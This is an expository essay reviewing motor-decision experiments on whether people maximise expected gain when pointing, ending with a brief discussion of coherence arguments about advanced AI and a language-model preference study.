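These comparisons of written and motor lotteries all concern which target to attempt. Once someone has chosen a bar, the best aim point is its middle. The 2003 experiments instead tested where people aim when there is a penalty on one side of a single target. The evidence of near-optimal performance is strongest for that choice, which nobody in the 2009, 2013 or 2015 experiments had to make.

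Some evidence suggests that people choose well between targets too, but it comes from only six participants. In *Humans Rapidly Estimate Expected Gain in Movement Planning*, Trommershäuser, Landy and Maloney (2006) showed participants two displays, each with a target circle and an overlapping penalty circle. Participants preferred the display with the higher expected gain, whether they chose by touching it or by pressing a key.

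In their 2014 paper, Jarvstad and colleagues measured both where people aimed and which target they chose. Sixteen people, eight in each of two experiments, chose between a small target worth 100 points and a larger one worth 50 points in the first experiment and 75 in the second. A miss lost them 25 points. The best aim point was always the centre of the chosen target, and people rarely aimed more than 1.35 mm from it. Their choice of target was less reliable. In the second experiment, most people chose the small target too often, even when the large one had a higher expected gain.

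Six of the eight people in the first experiment counted as optimal overall, but only one of the eight in the second did. Efficiencies were similar in the two experiments, but the test for optimality was easier to pass in the first because an ideal planner's score would vary more by chance there. Much of the difference in variation came from the experiments' different rewards.

The usual analysis also doesn't count avoidable scatter in people's movements as a mistake, because the ideal planner has the same scatter. People were less precise when they reached for large targets, and they moved faster than they needed to when a target was near. In a follow-up, three of five people were equally precise with small and large targets when asked to be. Comparing people with a planner that was equally precise for both sizes lowered their efficiency by about two percentage points.

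## What do the results show about whether agents maximise expected utility?

The statement that people maximise expected gain when they point could mean at least three things:

- People aim close to where they would earn the most points under the rules of the task.
- People choose as if they were maximising expected utility, for some way of valuing the outcomes.
- People's brains calculate the expected utility of different aim points and pick the highest.

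The touching experiments directly tested whether people aim where they would earn the most. We can learn much less from them about utility in general or about what the brain calculates.

### Why people could fail the pointing test

In the touching task, the experimenters set the payoffs in advance, and each person's scatter then determines the best aim point. If S2, the participant in the worked example, had aimed at the green centre despite a 500-point penalty, the model would have been wrong. People have failed tests of this kind, for example by pressing a button too close to the moment when the reward dropped to zero.

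Any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function, so the claim that people maximise it has content only if we limit what they can value. Otherwise, if S2 kept hitting the red circle, researchers could suppose afterwards that S2 enjoys hitting it, and if S2 aimed somewhere different every time, they could suppose that S2 values that exact sequence of touches most. The 2003 model sets a strict limit by assuming that people value points in proportion to their number.

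### What pointing leaves untested

Economists usually test expected utility through its axioms. Braun, Nagengast and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-Sensitivity in Sensorimotor Control*, list the four that von Neumann and Morgenstern used. Besides independence, they are:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, you prefer one or value them equally.
- **Transitivity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
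- **Continuity:** if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

Someone whose preferences meet all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility.

The touching task is a poor test of these axioms. A person picks one aim point per display and never compares the others in pairs, so we can't tell whether their preferences would form a cycle. They also have to touch somewhere even if they have no preference between two places, so their choice doesn't show that they have one. And when the penalty is zero, aim points differ only in the chance of winning 100 points. Anyone who prefers a higher chance to a lower one will aim at the centre, including someone who violates the independence axiom when choosing between gambles.

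A person who aimed perfectly on every display would choose aim points that were consistent with one another, but people have violated the axioms of expected utility in more direct tests. Besides the violations of independence in motor lotteries, Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people chose between visual tasks that differed in contrast and in distance from the centre of gaze. All but one person made intransitive choices.

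### Do people know how their own touches scatter?

To calculate the expected gain of an aim point, the brain would need a good estimate of the person's scatter. Zhang and colleagues tested whether people have one. Eighteen people practised touching a 1.4 cm circle within 400 milliseconds, 300 times. They then made 1,000 choices between a rectangle and a circle, each time picking the one they thought would be easier to hit. They didn't reach for the targets during this part, but they knew they would later attempt eight of the ones they had picked, for $1 a hit.

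Both targets in a pair were worth the same, so how people valued money didn't matter. Probability weighting didn't matter either, because someone who treats 40% as 35% and 30% as 28% still picks the target with the 40% chance. A wrong choice therefore suggested that the person had misjudged the scatter.

Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44. This makes a tall rectangle easier to hit than a wide one of the same size. For example, someone whose touches have a standard deviation of 4 mm horizontally and 5.76 mm vertically has a 43% chance of hitting a rectangle 5 mm wide and 20 mm tall. Turning the rectangle on its side lowers the chance to 33%.

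Most people's choices showed no sign of this knowledge. Eight of the eighteen chose roughly as if the larger target were always easier to hit, whatever its shape. The other ten accounted for how touches cluster around the aim point, and most had a fairly accurate idea of how widely their touches spread. But eight of those ten chose as if the spread were equal in all directions.

In a second experiment, twelve new people practised twice as much, and two of them still compared areas. The researchers then let everyone reach for each target immediately after choosing it. After this change, nobody compared areas, but half the group now underestimated their scatter, and most of those who had been wrong about its shape did not improve.

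People can make these errors and still score well in the touching task. Zhang and colleagues calculated that someone who thought their variance was a quarter of its true value would still earn 96% of the maximum, while someone who overestimated it fourfold would earn 74%. People in the 2003 task saw the result of every touch, which might have corrected overestimates but left underestimates, which reduce earnings less.

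The brain may have better information when it plans a real reach than when it judges an imaginary one. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because people had done well in an earlier experiment with similar choices.

### Choosing well without calculating

People could also choose the best action without calculating anything. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which act an agent chooses, not how the agent chooses it. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning out of habit may be maximising their expected utility. If calculating takes time and effort, a habit or rule of thumb may be the better way to choose.

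On the display in the worked example, S2 could earn within about a point of the maximum with a simple rule: aim a little under half a radius from the green centre when the penalty is 100, and almost a full radius away when it is 500. Other displays would need other distances, but expected gain often changes so little near the best aim point that a rough rule would still do well.

Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, count planning as a cost in the definition of the optimum itself. Their ideal planner starts with a habit, which is a probability p(a) of choosing each aim point a before the target appears. Once target w appears, the planner changes these probabilities to p(a|w). The bigger the change, the more information the planner has to process. The planner maximises

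average score − (1/β) × information processed,

where the information is measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats) and β sets how cheap planning is. The solution is

p(a|w) = p(a) exp(βV(w, a)) / Z(w).

Here V(w, a) is the expected score from aiming at a when the target is w, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is zero, the planner ignores the target and follows the habit. As β grows, the planner settles on the best aim point.

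Ten people moved a handle towards one of four overlapping circles, each 1 cm wide. They had to start within 300 milliseconds of seeing which circle was the target, or within a personal limit of about 200 milliseconds. Either way, they then had 300 milliseconds to move. With less time to plan, their movements scattered more, they hit the target less often, and the information they processed fell from an average of 1.56 bits to 1.42.

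When the four targets were equally likely, every participant's efficiency was above 90%. People were somewhat less efficient when one target was more likely than the others. Schach and colleagues used a different measure of efficiency from the 2003 study. On their scale, 100% is the best possible score for someone who processes the same amount of information as the participant, and zero is the best possible score without knowing which circle is the target.

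The researchers scored people's movements and used the same movements to estimate how much information each person processed, so a person who planned less faced a lower standard. The high efficiencies are evidence that people made good use of the planning they did, but not that they planned as much as they could. They also don't show how people planned, since the same upper limit applies to any method.

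### What are people maximising?

Even if people maximise something, it may not be their average payoff. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, tested this with physical effort. People could either accept a fixed effort, holding a spring-loaded handle 10 cm from its starting point, or try to hit a small target. If they hit it, they had to hold the handle at a shorter distance, and if they missed, at a longer one. The force grew in proportion to the distance.

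The researchers kept the variance of the gamble's effort at one of five levels while they changed its average. This let them find the average at which a person was equally willing to gamble or take the fixed effort. They described each person's choices with the formula

value = −(average effort) + θ × (variance of effort).

If θ is zero, the person cares only about the average. A person with a positive θ is risk seeking, and will accept more effort on average for the chance of an easy hold. Two participants had a θ of 0.12. By the formula, they would be equally happy with a certain 10 cm and a 50:50 gamble between 8 cm and 18 cm, which averages 13 cm.

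Of the 14 people in the analysis, nine were risk seeking, two were risk averse and three showed no clear sensitivity to risk. Nagengast and colleagues suggest that people may gamble on their own movements because they are overconfident. But in the experiments comparing motor and written lotteries, Jarvstad found that most people underestimated their accuracy. People may treat uncertainty from other sources differently. In an experiment described by Braun and colleagues, most people were risk averse when steering a ball that drifted at random.

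Nagengast and colleagues give two possible reasons why the touching experiments showed no such risk sensitivity. The stakes were only a few cents, and the experimenters did not vary the average and variance of the payoffs separately. Scores can also fail to reveal an aversion to losses. If S2 felt every 100-point penalty as a loss of 200, S2's best aim point would be about 5.5 mm from the green centre instead of 3.8 mm, but S2 would still earn about 95% of the maximum points.

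### When does caring about variance break the axioms?

Someone can care about variance and still maximise expected utility. Suppose a person values £x at x − bx², where b is small enough that more money is always better over the range in question. The average of x² equals the square of the average payoff plus the variance, so the person's expected utility depends only on the average and the variance, and a higher variance lowers it. Braun and colleagues give two further cases in which maximising expected utility agrees with trading off average against variance. In the first, payoffs follow a bell-shaped distribution and each extra pound is worth less than the last. In the second, payoffs vary over a small enough range that the trade-off approximates any smooth utility function with diminishing returns to money.

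In other cases, the trade-off breaks the independence axiom. Suppose someone scores every lottery by its average payoff minus 0.02 times its variance. A certain £100 scores 100 and getting nothing scores 0, so this person prefers the £100. By independence, they should also prefer a 10% chance of £100 to getting nothing. But that lottery has an average of £10 and a variance of 900, so it scores 10 − 18 = −8, and the person would turn it down even though it is free and they cannot lose money.

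The choices about effort don't need such a strange explanation. Nagengast and colleagues also fitted a model that, for a risk seeker, amounts to maximising the average of exp(−θx/2), where x is the effort. This is ordinary expected utility for someone who minds each extra centimetre less than the one before. The model described people's choices better than one in which only average effort mattered, and better than one with probability weighting. So these people may have been maximising expected utility, but not by minimising their average effort.

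### From pointing to agents in general

The touching experiments are evidence that practice and feedback can bring a system close to an optimum that it never explicitly calculates. Participants had no time to calculate the best aim point, and researchers found little sign that participants corrected their aim gradually during the scored trials. When the penalties began, participants adjusted their aim to payoffs they had not practised with, so they were not just repeating movements that had earned points before.

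These results fall far short of showing that agents in general maximise expected utility. The experimenters told people what to care about, so good performance can't show that people have stable goals of their own. The task was also narrow, and people did worse when the best plan needed a large detour or an aim point inside a penalty circle. Most importantly, people who point well can be inconsistent when they choose between gambles, even gambles on their own pointing, so someone can be good at reaching one goal without ranking different goals consistently.

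### Coherence arguments about advanced AI

Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, because they would otherwise accept avoidable losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a person who prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin flip decides whether this person gets to play, and a switch sets whether they would play for the certain $1 million or the 90% chance of $5 million. Before the flip, the person pays a penny to move the switch from the $1 million to the $5 million gamble. If the coin allows play, they pay another penny to move it back. They would have saved both pennies by leaving the switch alone. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too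 much computation, but argues that a powerful AI may still look coherent to us if we can't see it making such mistakes.

Critics object that an agent can lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally. This violates completeness, but the agent can avoid losses by never taking an option worse than one it has turned down. John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *Why Not Subagents?* that such an agent could do better by committing in advance to fill the gaps in its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes their claim that the gaps lead to avoidable losses, and notes that Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down relies on such gaps. Johan Gustafsson defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments*, but he finds only something close to a guaranteed-loss argument for continuity. Other critics point out that an inconsistency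 does no harm unless someone exploits it, and that removing it may take more resources than it saves. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) argues that AI systems with preferences face some pressure towards coherence, but that it may be very weak.

The pointing results could support either side. They show practice bringing behaviour close to an optimum, but even after feedback people misjudged their own scatter in ways that would have had little effect on their scores. They also can't show that good performance in one task carries over to others, and a recent experiment with language models gives a reason to doubt that it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. Each model's choices fitted a consistent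 ranking, which correctly predicted about 94% of its other choices. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work a model did for a high-ranked outcome over its work for a low-ranked one only 51% of the time. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, judges preferred the result 77% of the time.
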